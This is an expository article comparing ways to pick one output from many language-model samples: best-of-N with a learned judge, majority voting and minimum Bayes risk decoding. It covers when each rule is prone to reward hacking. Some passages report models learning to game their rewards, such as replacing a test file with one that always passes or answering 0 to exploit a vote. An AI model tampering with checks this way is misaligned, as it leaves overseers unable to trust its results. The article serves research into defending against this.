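# Selecting outputs by consensus as a defense against exploiting a learned judge

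## Picking one output from many, and how a learned judge is exploited

A language model generates text by sampling one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time from a probability distribution over possible next tokens, so running the same prompt twice usually gives two different texts. Many systems use this variation by sampling N outputs for a prompt, called candidates, and returning one. The output the user sees then depends on both the model and the rule that picks among the candidates.

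A common way to pick one output from many is to take the one that a learned judge, a second model, scores highest. The judge may be a reward model trained on human choices between pairs of responses, a metric that grades translations, or a language model instructed to act as an examiner. Its score stands in for true quality, such as whether an answer is correct or how careful human raters would mark it. Because the judge learned from limited data, it misjudges some outputs, and always picking the top score tends to select ones it overrates. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises while true quality stays the same or falls.

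Consensus methods leave the judge out. They compare the candidates with one another and return the one that agrees most with the rest.

### The selection rules

Write x for the prompt, yᵢ for the i-th of the N candidates, and r(x, yᵢ) for the judge's score. Best-of-N returns the candidate with the highest score:

ŷ = argmaxᵢ r(x, yᵢ)

Here argmax means "the item for which the quantity is largest". The rule requires N samples and N calls to the judge. *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues, 2024) gives three reasons for the rule's popularity: the language model doesn't need retraining, a change in human preferences requires only a new judge, and the method works even when the user can't access the model's internals.

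Majority voting suits questions with a short final answer. The model writes out its reasoning and ends with an answer aᵢ, and the rule returns the most common answer:

â = argmaxₐ Σᵢ 1[aᵢ = a]

The bracket equals 1 when the two answers match and 0 when they do not. Only the final answers are compared, so two candidates that reach 18 by different steps both count for 18. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced this procedure for language models and called it "self-consistency".

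Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding extends the idea to texts that are rarely identical. It needs a utility function u(y, y′), a measure of how well one text matches another. Decision theory recommends the output with the highest expected utility, given one's uncertainty about what the right output is. If the model's own distribution p(y | x) represents that uncertainty, the best choice is the text y′ that maximizes

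Σ p(y | x) · u(y, y′), summed over every possible text y

Nobody can compute this sum, since the possible texts are unlimited in number. In practice the samples take the place of the distribution:

ŷ = argmaxᵢ (1/N) Σⱼ u(yᵢ, yⱼ)

Each yⱼ serves as a pseudo-reference, taking the place of the human reference translation in an ordinary evaluation. "Risk" in the method's name means expected loss, which is utility with the sign reversed. The sum includes the comparison of yᵢ with itself, but this doesn't affect the choice if every text has the same utility against itself, because the term then adds the same amount to every candidate. As Jinnai and colleagues point out, the rule picks the medoid, which is the most central sample when u measures closeness.

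Consensus selection takes on the order of N² comparisons for N samples, so 30 samples already require several hundred. Candidates and pseudo-references can also come from separate sets. This may be useful because, as Bertsch, Xie and colleagues (2023) explain in *It's MBR All the Way Down*, the pseudo-references should represent the whole range of what the model might write, whereas the candidates should come only from the better part of that range.

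Majority voting is a special case of choosing the candidate with the highest average utility. If u(yᵢ, yⱼ) is 1 when the two final answers are identical and 0 otherwise, the average utility of candidate i is the fraction of the N samples that share its answer, which is its share of the vote. The candidate with the highest average utility therefore has the most common answer. Bertsch and colleagues set out this equivalence, which is exact apart from tie-breaking.

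Consensus depends heavily on what the utility compares. Exact matching on final answers pools votes from many different chains of reasoning, but on whole texts it pools almost none. In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, Eikema and Aziz (2020) drew 1,000 samples per sentence from translation models. All 1,000 were different for between 41.5% and 87.3% of the test sentences, depending on the language pair. When every sample is different, exact matching gives each candidate only its own vote. Free text therefore needs a utility that gives partial credit, and any such measure has its own biases.

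### Five candidates

Suppose a model produces five candidate translations of the German sentence *Die letzte Fähre fährt heute Abend um neun* (the last ferry leaves this evening at nine). The judge scores and true qualities below are invented. In practice, nobody would know the true qualities in the last column.

| Candidate | Text | Judge score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The ferry leaves at nine | 0.62 | 0.60 |
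| 2 | The ferry leaves at nine | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 3 | The last ferry leaves tonight at nine | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| 4 | The last ferry departs tonight at nine | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| 5 | Tonight the last ferry departs promptly at ten | 0.93 | 0.30 |

The utility between two candidates is twice the number of words they share, divided by their combined word count. Candidates 1 and 3 share five words and have twelve in total, so their utility is 10/12, or 0.83. Each candidate's average excludes its comparison with itself.

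| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate 1 | – | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Candidate 2 | 1.00 | – | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Candidate 3 | 0.83 | 0.83 | – | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Candidate 4 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.86 | – | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Candidate 5 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.80 | – | 0.60 |

Best-of-N returns candidate 5, which reads smoothly but gives the wrong hour. A majority vote over whole texts returns "The ferry leaves at nine", the only text with two votes, which is accurate but omits "last" and "tonight". An exact-match vote treats candidates 3 and 4 as different answers, although they differ by only one verb. MBR decoding counts their overlap and returns candidate 3.

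The result depends on the samples and the utility, and different numbers could favor any of the rules. The wrong hour barely lowers word overlap, so candidate 5 still scores 0.80 against candidate 4.

The same table shows that drawing more samples can make best-of-N's output worse. If the system had stopped after four candidates, best-of-N would have returned candidate 4, with a score of 0.87 and a true quality of 0.90. Adding the fifth candidate raises the winning score to 0.93 but lowers the true quality of the output to 0.30.

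### Why the highest score misleads

Each score can be modeled as the output's true quality plus an error. The highest-scoring candidate is likely to be good, but the judge is also likely to have overrated it, because high quality and a positive error both raise the score. Even if the judge's errors average zero over all outputs, they average above zero over the winners. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) treats this effect as a case of the winner's curse, the tendency of auction winners to have overestimated the prize.

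This alone does not make true quality fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work through the simplest model, in which quality X and error Z are independent and both follow a normal distribution. Given a score s, the expected true quality is

E[X] + (s − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

The fraction at the end is the share of each extra point of score that reflects real quality. It is a half when quality and error have equal variance, and a quarter when error has three times the variance of quality. The share never goes below zero, so in this model a larger N always improves quality on average, but by less than it raises the score.

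Quality falls only if the judge's errors are worse than that among the top-scoring outputs. A rare flaw that the judge overrates is enough. Suppose one output in 1,000 has such a flaw, and the judge scores it above every output without one. Best-of-N then returns a flawed output about 1% of the time with 10 candidates, 10% with 100, and 63% with 1,000. Meanwhile, the ordinary benefit of choosing among more candidates levels off, so average quality first rises and then drops.

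Gao and colleagues expect that most of the fall in their experiments occurs because harder selection produces outputs unlike those the judge was trained on, and patterns that held in training stop holding. They give length as an example. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, the judge may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. This explanation is reasonable, but it rests on indirect evidence, namely the shape of the curves and the failure of the simple noise model to reproduce them.

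### The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted

Measuring the rise and fall with human raters would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in their place. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers held some pairs back for validation and trained smaller judges, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then used the smaller judges to select outputs and tracked how the gold model scored those outputs.

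To put best-of-N and reinforcement learning on one scale, they measured how far each had moved from the original model, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This quantity is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. For best-of-N it has a closed form, which Gao and colleagues credit to earlier work on summarization:

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

The formula can be derived as follows if no two candidates tie. Let F be the fraction of the model's outputs that score below a given output. The chance that best-of-N returns this output is N · F^(N−1) times the chance that the model writes it in a single draw, because the other N − 1 candidates must all score lower. KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio N · F^(N−1) over the outputs that best-of-N returns. The average of log F over those outputs is −1/N, so the KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N.

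Five candidates give a divergence of 0.8, a thousand give 5.9, and 60,000 give 10.0. Each doubling of N adds only about 0.7, so best-of-N stays fairly close to the original model unless N is very large.

With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score under best-of-N followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α sets how fast the gain starts and β how strongly over-selection eats into it. The curve peaks at d = α/2β and is back at the original model's level at d = α/β. To get a feel for the scale, imagine a judge whose peak lies at d = 2. That is a divergence of 4, or roughly 150 candidates. The gain would vanish entirely only at d = 4, which would take some 24 million.

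Gao and colleagues chose this form after trying several on data up to N = 1,000, so a good fit to that data would be weak evidence for it. The formula also predicted the results well when they tested it at N = 60,000. Larger judges had a smaller β, and more training data also helped, although judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. For reinforcement learning, the best fit was a different curve, d(α − β log d), and training needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N to reach the same gain. They concluded that KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing how hard two different methods optimize.

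These results come from GPT-3-era models in one setting, with a gold reward model in place of people. The curves don't measure any gap between the gold model and what people want.

Later work also finds that stronger selection can eventually reduce true quality, depending on the conditions. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* derives four ways true quality can change as selection gets stronger: it can improve steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or decline from the start. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) finds that ordinary best-of-N performance rises and then falls as N increases. Jinnai and colleagues saw performance drop beyond N = 32 when their judge had little training data.

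The amount of selection a judge can usefully guide depends on how much data it was trained on. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that, in a model where true quality is normally distributed, the achievable gain grows at most like √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons available to train the judge and K is the KL divergence allowed. Once K exceeds roughly log M, further selection no longer raises this limit. In best-of-N, K is close to log N, which suggests that the useful number of candidates grows roughly in proportion to the number of training comparisons, while the gain grows very slowly.

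The experiments used N up to 8,192, a 70-billion-parameter gold model, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Each judge's best gain closely followed √log M. For the smallest judges, plain log M fitted about as well, so the slow growth is better established than its exact form.

### Where consensus selection came from

Speech recognition had a version of the problem in the 1990s. Recognizers returned the most probable sentence, but engineers scored them on the number of wrong words, and the most probable sentence may not have the fewest expected errors. Suppose a recognizer gives 40% to one six-word sentence and 30% each to two others, which differ from each other by one word and from the first by four. Choosing the first sentence gives 2.4 wrong words on average, while choosing either of the others gives 1.9. *Explicit Word Error Minimization in N-best List Rescoring* (Stolcke, Konig and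 Weintraub, 1997) presented an algorithm that minimizes the expected number of word errors, and *Minimum Bayes-risk automatic speech recognition* (Goel and Byrne, 2000) developed the approach under its current name, minimum Bayes risk.

In *Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding for Statistical Machine Translation* (2004), Kumar and Byrne applied MBR decoding to translation. Their system listed the 1,000 most probable English versions of a Chinese sentence and returned the one closest on average to all the likely versions, which they called a "consensus translation". They also showed that the usual rule, returning the most probable output, is MBR decoding with a loss that penalizes every mismatch equally, whether it is a good paraphrase or nonsense.

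Interest in MBR decoding faded as neural networks took over translation, and Eikema and Aziz revived it in 2020. With neural systems, searching more thoroughly for the most probable translation often produced worse translations, and the most probable output was frequently an empty string. This closely resembles reward hacking, with the model's own probability as the judge. Eikema and Aziz found that empty strings were rare among random samples. When 1,000 draws did include one, it appeared about once, and most utilities would rank it near the bottom because it resembled the other samples so little. They therefore remarked that under MBR decoding "occasional pathologies in the set pose no threat".

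In their first experiments, MBR decoding used 30 samples and a word-matching metric called METEOR as the utility. It beat the standard search on average for Nepali and Sinhala, which had little training data, but lost for German, by 34.4 to 37.1 on the news test set.

Two years later, Wang and colleagues introduced self-consistency, which started from a different idea. They suspected that correct lines of reasoning, even when they vary, end in the same answer more often than faulty ones do. With 40 samples per question, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model on a set of grade-school mathematics problems from 56.5% to 74.4%, without any trained judge. They noted that applying the method to free text would require a good measure of whether two outputs agree. A utility function provides such a measure. Bertsch and colleagues explicitly connected self-consistency to MBR decoding in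 2023, and *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* (2025) likewise interprets the "consensus" scores of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 as MBR decoding with exact match. *Re-evaluating Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2025) returns to MBR decoding for speech, citing its success with text.

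## What agreement protects against and what it lets through

Whether consensus helps against a flawed judge depends mainly on how often the model produces outputs that the judge overrates. A majority vote ignores the judge's scores, so each of these outputs gets one vote, however high its score. Consensus is a strong defense while such outputs are rare, but it fails once they are common.

### A rare exploit

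Suppose 1% of a model's answers to a question contain a trick that makes the judge score them above everything else, and that these answers are all wrong. The chance that at least one of 128 candidates contains the trick is

1 − 0.99^128 ≈ 0.72

Best-of-N returns a wrong answer in all of those cases. A vote returns a wrong answer only if that answer is the most common. On average, 1.3 of the 128 candidates contain the trick, whereas the correct answer gets about 26 votes if 20% of samples reach it.

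Cordero-Encinar and Duncan (2025), in *Certified Self-Consistency*, give a limit on how often luck can reverse such a lead. If two answers have shares p and q of the model's output, with p the larger, the chance that the less common answer ties or wins after N independent samples is at most

[1 − (√p − √q)²]^N

The correct answer doesn't need a majority, as long as no wrong answer is more common. If the model gives the correct answer 20% of the time and a particular wrong answer 1% of the time, the chance that the wrong answer is more common among 128 samples is less than one in ten million.

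With few candidates, best-of-N is also fairly safe from a rare exploit. If 1% of outputs use the exploit, a set of four will include one only 4% of the time. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. If a judge's flaw affects only the top fraction δ of its scores, it can change the average quality of best-of-N's output by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^N of the full quality range. The flaw has little effect until N approaches 1/δ, so testing best-of-N with 8 candidates reveals almost nothing about flaws that would matter at 1,000.

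Gui and colleagues also looked for such failures in public data, pairing 13 reward models with five tasks and using 32 responses per prompt. In 6 of the 65 pairings, all involving code generation, the responses in the top eighth of the judge's ranking were worse than the average response. With one judge, Eurus-RM-7B, correctness peaked at two candidates and had fallen 5.9 percentage points by 32. Three others did worse than a single random response from the start, by 7.6 to 17.1 points at 32 candidates. Most pairings showed no problem for consensus to solve, but an exploit that appears in 1% of responses would turn up in a pool of 32 on only about 28% of prompts. Gui and colleagues point out that a pool can't rule out a decline at sizes larger than its own.

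### The same exploit after training

Now suppose the exploit appears in 60% of samples. This can happen when developers have trained the model against the same judge, because reinforcement learning makes high-scoring outputs more frequent. The table shows how often each method returns the exploit, assuming that the judge ranks exploits first, all exploits end in the same wrong answer, and every other sample is correct.

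| Share of samples with the exploit | One random sample | Best of 128 | Vote over 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 72% | almost never |
| 60% | 60% | almost always | 99% |

In the second row, voting is worse than not selecting. Voting over five samples raises the chance of returning the exploit from 60% to 68%, and that chance approaches 100% as more samples are added.

Experiments have produced exploits this common. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle in two program files, one with the problem and one with the test of the solution. A model could solve the puzzle or tamper with a file. About 1.2% of the 15,599 fine-tuning examples contained tampering, and the fine-tuned models began reinforcement learning with a tampering rate near zero. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct tampered in 85% of its random samples. The smaller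 Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct reached 60% without having seen the fine-tuning examples, while Llama3.1-8B stayed near zero. The reward came from a test file, not a learned judge, but reinforcement learning amplifies whatever earns reward in either case.

Even if a model tampers in 60% of its samples, an exploit can lose the vote, because the exploits must also count as the same answer. The 7B model nearly always replaced the test with one that always passes. The 3B model changed the puzzle's target to match an expression it could compute, which could leave its exploits with many different results. If exploits make up 60% of samples but split evenly over ten answers, each answer gets 6%, and a correct answer with 25% still wins. The 60% may also be an average over problems where the model always tampers and problems where it never does.

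How often an exploit appears before training is a poor guide to how often it appears afterwards. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 reinforcement learning runs on programming problems and marked the first step at which at least half the samples were hacks. At roughly that point, a vote between one exploit and one correct answer would start to select the exploit. Some models that hacked more at the start took longer to reach that point than models that hacked less. The learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of samples per prompt affected the timing.

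A developer considering consensus should therefore sample from the model as it will be used. Even by checking a few samples by hand, the developer can find a common exploit. An exploit that makes up 60% of outputs for a prompt will appear about 12 times in 20 samples, while one that makes up 1% has an 82% chance of not appearing at all.

### What averaging removes from a utility score

MBR decoding adds another source of error, because its utility function can misjudge how well two texts match. To see which errors averaging removes, it helps to split the utility between candidate i and pseudo-reference j into four parts:

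u(yᵢ, yⱼ) = s(yᵢ, yⱼ) + bᵢ + c · fᵢ · fⱼ + εᵢⱼ

This formula is illustrative and was not fitted to data. The term s is the real similarity of the two texts. The bias bᵢ is a bonus that candidate i receives regardless of the pseudo-reference, perhaps for its length or style. The flaw indicator f is 1 for a text with a particular flaw and 0 otherwise, so the bonus c applies only when both texts have the flaw. The last term, ε, is random noise with mean zero, independent across comparisons.

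Averaging over N pseudo-references gives

average utility of i = average real similarity + bᵢ + c · fᵢ · q + noise of typical size σ/√N

where q is the fraction of pseudo-references with the flaw and σ is the typical size of the noise in one comparison. If σ is 0.10, the noise shrinks to 0.05 with 4 pseudo-references, 0.01 with 100 and 0.001 with 10,000. A candidate bias of 0.03 stays at 0.03 throughout. If c is 0.20, a shared flaw adds 0.002 when 1% of the pseudo-references have it and 0.12 when 60% do, however many there are.

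We compare a sound candidate with a flawed one, using enough pseudo-references that we can ignore the noise. For simplicity, we assume that real similarity stays the same as the flaw spreads.

| Candidate | Real similarity | Candidate bias | Shared-flaw bonus | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0.700 |
| Flawed, 1% of pseudo-references share the flaw | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.002 | 0.652 |
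| Flawed, 60% share the flaw | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.770 |

The two candidates tie when 25% of the pseudo-references share the flaw, and the flawed candidate wins above that share. A flawed candidate can therefore win even when most samples don't have its flaw.

A large enough candidate bias can make even a rare output win. If the flawed candidate's bias were 0.10 instead of 0.03, its average utility would be 0.722 with only 1% of the pseudo-references sharing its flaw, and MBR decoding would return it. Learned utilities can have such biases, and researchers have measured several in translation metrics. Voting by exact answer match gives no credit for style or length, so it avoids this bias and protects better against rare exploits than MBR decoding with a learned utility.

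Averaging sharply reduces the winner's curse that comes from noise. If 100 candidates are equally good and a judge scores each one once, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.10, the winner's score is about 0.25 too high on average. If each score is instead an average over 100 pseudo-references with independent noise, the winner's score is only about 0.025 too high. Averaging does not reduce candidate biases, and a larger pool of candidates is more likely to include one with a large bias.

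In *Diversity Explains Inference Scaling Laws*, Kamigaito, Deguchi and colleagues (2024) compare MBR decoding's quality estimates with human ones. They show that the squared error of the averaged estimate equals the average squared error of the individual estimates minus their variance. Suppose people rate a candidate 0.30, and comparisons with two pseudo-references give 0.60 and 0.80. The average squared error is 0.17 and the variance is 0.01, which leaves a squared error of 0.16. If the comparisons had given 0.10 and 0.50, the errors would have canceled. Averaging therefore helps when errors point in different directions, but shared flaws push them in the same direction.

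The analysis also contains a covariance term, which measures how far different pseudo-references favor the same candidates. This term lowers the useful spread, and its weight, 1 − 1/N, approaches 1 as N grows. Pseudo-references can favor the same candidates because they share errors or because those candidates are better, and the formula can't distinguish the two cases.

*Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) bounds how far the method falls short of the best possible output, measured against what people would write. The main sampling term shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many. More samples don't reduce two other terms, which come from the distance between the model's distribution and the human one and from errors in the utility function. The proof assumes a utility that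 compares two texts through fixed numerical representations, so it doesn't cover widely used learned translation metrics such as COMET.

### What each rule returns with unlimited samples

As N grows, luck matters less and each rule settles on a particular kind of output.

| Rule | Output with unlimited samples | When this is a bad output |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | One from the very top of the judge's ranking | The judge's highest scores go to flawed outputs |
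| Majority vote | The model's most common answer | The most common answer is wrong |
| MBR decoding | The candidate with the highest expected utility under the model's distribution | Biases or common flaws outweigh real similarity |

As N grows, the quality of best-of-N's output depends on how often the judge makes very large errors. Gui and colleagues work this out for the case where true quality is bounded and the judge's errors are independent of it. With normally distributed errors, quality rises toward the best available, because a very high score remains good evidence of quality. With heavy-tailed errors, where very large errors are much more frequent, an extreme score is almost no evidence of quality, and the average quality of the output falls back to that of a random sample. If the judge's errors vary most on bad outputs, average quality can fall even lower, even with normally distributed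 errors.

A judge with a low average error can still select bad outputs when the number of candidates, N, is large. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that the loss from a judge's mistakes can grow roughly as √(N · ε²), where ε² is the judge's average squared error on the model's outputs. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1 and ε² is only 0.0001. All of that error could come from the judge giving a perfect rating to one worthless output in 10,000. With 10,000 candidates, there is a 63% chance that at least one such output appears.

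Taking more samples makes a vote more likely to return the most common answer, whether that answer is correct or an exploit. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan show that if the samples are independent and one answer is strictly the most common, the chance of returning any other answer falls exponentially with the number of samples. For two answers with shares of 60% and 40%, their bound guarantees that 150 samples give at least 95% confidence of returning the more common one.

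In MBR decoding, adding pseudo-references reduces noise, but adding candidates eventually brings in every output the model can produce, including the rare ones with the largest bias. If candidates and pseudo-references come from separate sets, a developer can add pseudo-references while keeping the candidate set small, which limits the search for biased outputs.

### Correct answers that few samples reach

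Consensus rejects rare outputs whether they are exploits or insights. If only 1% of samples solve a hard problem and a wrong answer is more common, the vote discards the solution because it is rare, just as it would discard a rare exploit.

Drawing more samples makes this worse. In *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025), a theorem limits the chance that a correct answer with share p wins or ties against a wrong answer with a larger share r:

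exp(−N · (√r − √p)²)

If the correct answer has a 10% share and a wrong one has 40%, this simplifies to exp(−N/10). With 50 samples, the vote returns the correct answer less than 1% of the time. But at least one sample contains the correct answer 99.5% of the time, so a judge that reliably recognized it would almost always find it.

In *Best-of-∞*, Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2026) drew 160 answers from Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning model for each of the 30 problems in the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a high-school contest. At least one answer was correct on 29 problems, but the most common answer was correct on only 25. Of the four problems where a correct answer appeared but was not the most common, one had a single correct answer out of 160 and two had five each.

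The fourth had 45 correct answers (28%) but still lost to a more common wrong one. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B won the vote on another problem with only 20% of its answers correct, because its wrong answers were more scattered. Neither model solved problem 15 in 245 combined attempts. Both gave 147 most often, but the correct answer was 735.

With five GPT-OSS-20B answers per problem, a random pick was correct 76.3% of the time and a majority vote 85.4%. Always choosing a correct answer when one was present would have given 91.0%, so voting gained 9.2 of the 14.8 points that perfect selection could have added. The three reward models tested did worse than voting in this case, at about 80%, although they could in principle pick a rare correct answer.

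### Is majority voting robust to reward hacking?

Komiyama and colleagues describe majority voting as "robust to reward hacking" and see "minimal risk" in drawing more samples. Citing Huang and colleagues, they contrast it with selection by reward models, where drawing more samples can do harm.

The claim about reward hacking holds for the selection step, because a vote uses no judge's score and so drawing more candidates can't exploit the judge. It fails if training has already made an exploit the model's most common answer. Huang and colleagues provide no evidence on that case, since their main experiments compare best-of-N with a more cautious use of the same reward model, not with voting. They show that the harm from best-of-N depends heavily on the judge. With 8,192 candidates for grade-school mathematics problems, selecting with the weakest of four reward models lowered the accuracy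 of Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini by 5.6% relative to a single sample, while selecting with the largest raised it by 13.1%.

A model can also learn during training to exploit the vote itself. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a model rewarded for agreement learned to answer 0 to unrelated science problems.

"Minimal risk" fairly describes the average in Komiyama and colleagues' own data. Replacing one Phi-4-reasoning sample with an unlimited vote raises accuracy on the contest from 64.3% to 83.3%. The five problems with a wrong most common answer reduce that gain by only about 1.2 points, because the model rarely solved most of them. The loss on a single problem can be much larger. On one of the five, 28% of the answers were correct, and voting lowers accuracy to zero.

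The average depends on the mix of problems. A vote helps when the model's most common answer is usually right, as it was for these models on this contest. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that for small models on hard science questions, a vote over 64 samples is less accurate than a single sample on most problems. It also tests whether the share of samples that agree, or the model's uncertainty about each token, can identify the problems where voting would help, using only a few samples and no judge. Neither can, so strong agreement among the first few samples is not enough to show that more samples are safe.

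## Majority voting when answers can be compared exactly

Majority voting needs answers short enough for a program to decide whether two of them are the same, such as a number, an option letter or a name. With one model, the procedure is:

1. Sample N outputs in separate calls with the same prompt and settings. Keep the temperature, which controls how much the outputs vary, above zero.
2. Extract the final answer from each output with a fixed rule.
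3. Convert equivalent answers to one form, so that 0.5 and 1/2 count together.
4. Count the votes and return the most common answer.
5. If answers tie for the lead, apply a rule chosen in advance, such as a random pick.
6. Record the margin, which is the leader's share of the vote minus the runner-up's.

Answer extraction sometimes fails. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, five extraction passes found an answer in 99.5% of one model's outputs and 98.6% of another's, and the rest did not count as votes. Rare failures are harmless, but if many outputs hit a length limit before reaching an answer, the vote includes only the shorter chains of reasoning.

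Merging equivalent answers can decide a close vote. *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that produced 99 answers when asked who wrote the novel *Intensity*. "Stephen King" received 47 votes, the correct answer "Dean Koontz" 42, and "Steven King" one. Merging the two spellings gives King 48 votes and does not change the winner. If eight of those 48 had used the misspelling, Koontz would have won an unmerged count by 42 to 40. Merging makes the count reflect the model's answers more accurately, whether they are right or wrong. A rule that merges too much makes the count less accurate, for example by ignoring minus signs and counting 6 and −6 as the same answer.

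Ties are uncommon with many samples. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, found them in 7.5% of 50-sample votes on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and 0.8% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. They broke ties by choosing the lowest label. On AIME, where every answer is an integer from 0 to 999, this favors small numbers, a bias that choosing randomly among the tied answers avoids.

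### How many samples are enough

The number of samples needed depends mainly on δ, the gap between the shares that the model's most common and second most common answers would have under unlimited sampling. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan derive a sufficient number from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent samples is likely to be from its expected value.

Take one rival. Each sample adds 1 to the leader's lead, subtracts 1 from it or leaves it unchanged, and the average change is at least δ. The inequality then limits the chance that the lead is zero or negative after N samples to exp(−Nδ²/2). With k possible answers there are k − 1 rivals, so the chance that any of them catches up is at most (k − 1) · exp(−Nδ²/2). To keep this below an accepted error rate ε, it is enough to have

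N ≥ (2/δ²) · log((k − 1)/ε)

The table applies the formula to a question with four options and an error rate of 5%.

| True gap between the top two answers | Sufficient number of samples |
|---|---|
| 50 percentage points | 33 |
| 20 points | 205 |
| 10 points | 819 |
| 5 points | 3,276 |

Halving the gap quadruples the number of samples needed. The number of possible answers matters much less. Increasing it from four to 1,000 multiplies the samples needed by only 2.4.

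The formula is conservative. For two answers with shares of 70% and 30%, it gives 38 samples, but an exact calculation shows that about 15 are enough for 95% confidence. A larger practical problem is that δ is unknown before sampling. If a developer checks after every sample and stops once the observed lead looks large, the lead is more likely to be due to chance. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan therefore propose a stopping rule, the Martingale Majority Certificate, whose error guarantee holds however often the developer checks. It tests whether the leading answer is reliably ahead of the runner-up and of all other answers combined.

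These guarantees assume that the samples are independent, that they all come from the same distribution, and that one answer is strictly more likely than any other. Separate calls with the same prompt and fixed settings should come close to meeting the first two assumptions. If the top two answers are equally likely, no number of samples is enough to reliably favor one of them.

Cordero-Encinar and Duncan write that enough samples make the vote "correct" with high probability, but their theorem doesn't involve the true answer. If a model gives one wrong answer 90% of the time and the right answer 10% of the time, their formula certifies the wrong answer at 95% confidence after 10 samples.

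### When more votes lower accuracy

Suppose a test has equal numbers of easier and harder questions, each with one right answer and one wrong one. A single sample is right 70% of the time on the easier questions and 40% of the time on the harder ones.

| Votes | Accuracy on easier questions | Accuracy on harder questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
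| 11 | 0.92 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| 101 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.51 |

With 101 votes, the system is less accurate than with one. To see why, consider what two extra votes can do. They change the result only if the leader was ahead by a single vote and both new votes go to the other answer. If a sample is right with probability p, and the system already has K = 2M − 1 votes, two more change its accuracy by

C(K, M) · [p(1 − p)]^M · (2p − 1)

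where C(K, M) is the number of ways to choose M votes out of K. The last factor is positive when p is above one half and negative when it is below. Leaving out C(K, M), which is the same for both types, the easier questions gain 0.4 · 0.21^M and the harder ones lose 0.2 · 0.24^M. The gain starts out larger but shrinks faster, because the easier questions are further from an even split and settle sooner. The gain is still larger at M = 5, the step from 9 votes to 11. From M = 6 onward the loss is larger, so 11 votes is the best number for this test.

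Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, derive a general formula for the best number of votes. If a fraction α of the questions are of the easier type, with accuracy p₁, and the rest have accuracy p₂, accuracy peaks near

K* = 2 · log[α(2p₁ − 1) / ((1 − α)(1 − 2p₂))] / log[p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁))]

as long as p₁ + p₂ is above 1 and there are enough harder questions for a peak to exist. The example gives 10.4. Other mixtures produce the opposite curve, where accuracy falls at first and then recovers.

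Chen and colleagues also observed this rise and fall in practice, using GPT-3.5 on multiple-choice questions. On 500 fact-checking questions, accuracy rose and then declined as they increased the number of votes from 2 to 1,000. More votes raised accuracy on questions where the model's most common answer was right and lowered it on the rest. On one of the harder questions, the model gave the right answer 34% of the time and a particular wrong answer 56% of the time.

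The curve can be predicted by fitting it to results for a few numbers of votes, but this requires questions with known answers, because the votes alone don't reveal which group a question belongs to. A developer with a few hundred such questions can simply measure accuracy at several values of N, and should do so before paying for more samples.

The GPQA-Diamond results in *When Self-Consistency Backfires* show that voting can also raise average accuracy while doing harm on most questions. Neither model tested had special training in reasoning.

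| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, one sample | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Average accuracy, vote over 64 | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| Questions where voting lowers accuracy | 56.6% | 65.7% |
| Largest loss on one question | 47 points | 46 points |
| Largest gain on one question | 66 points | 70 points |

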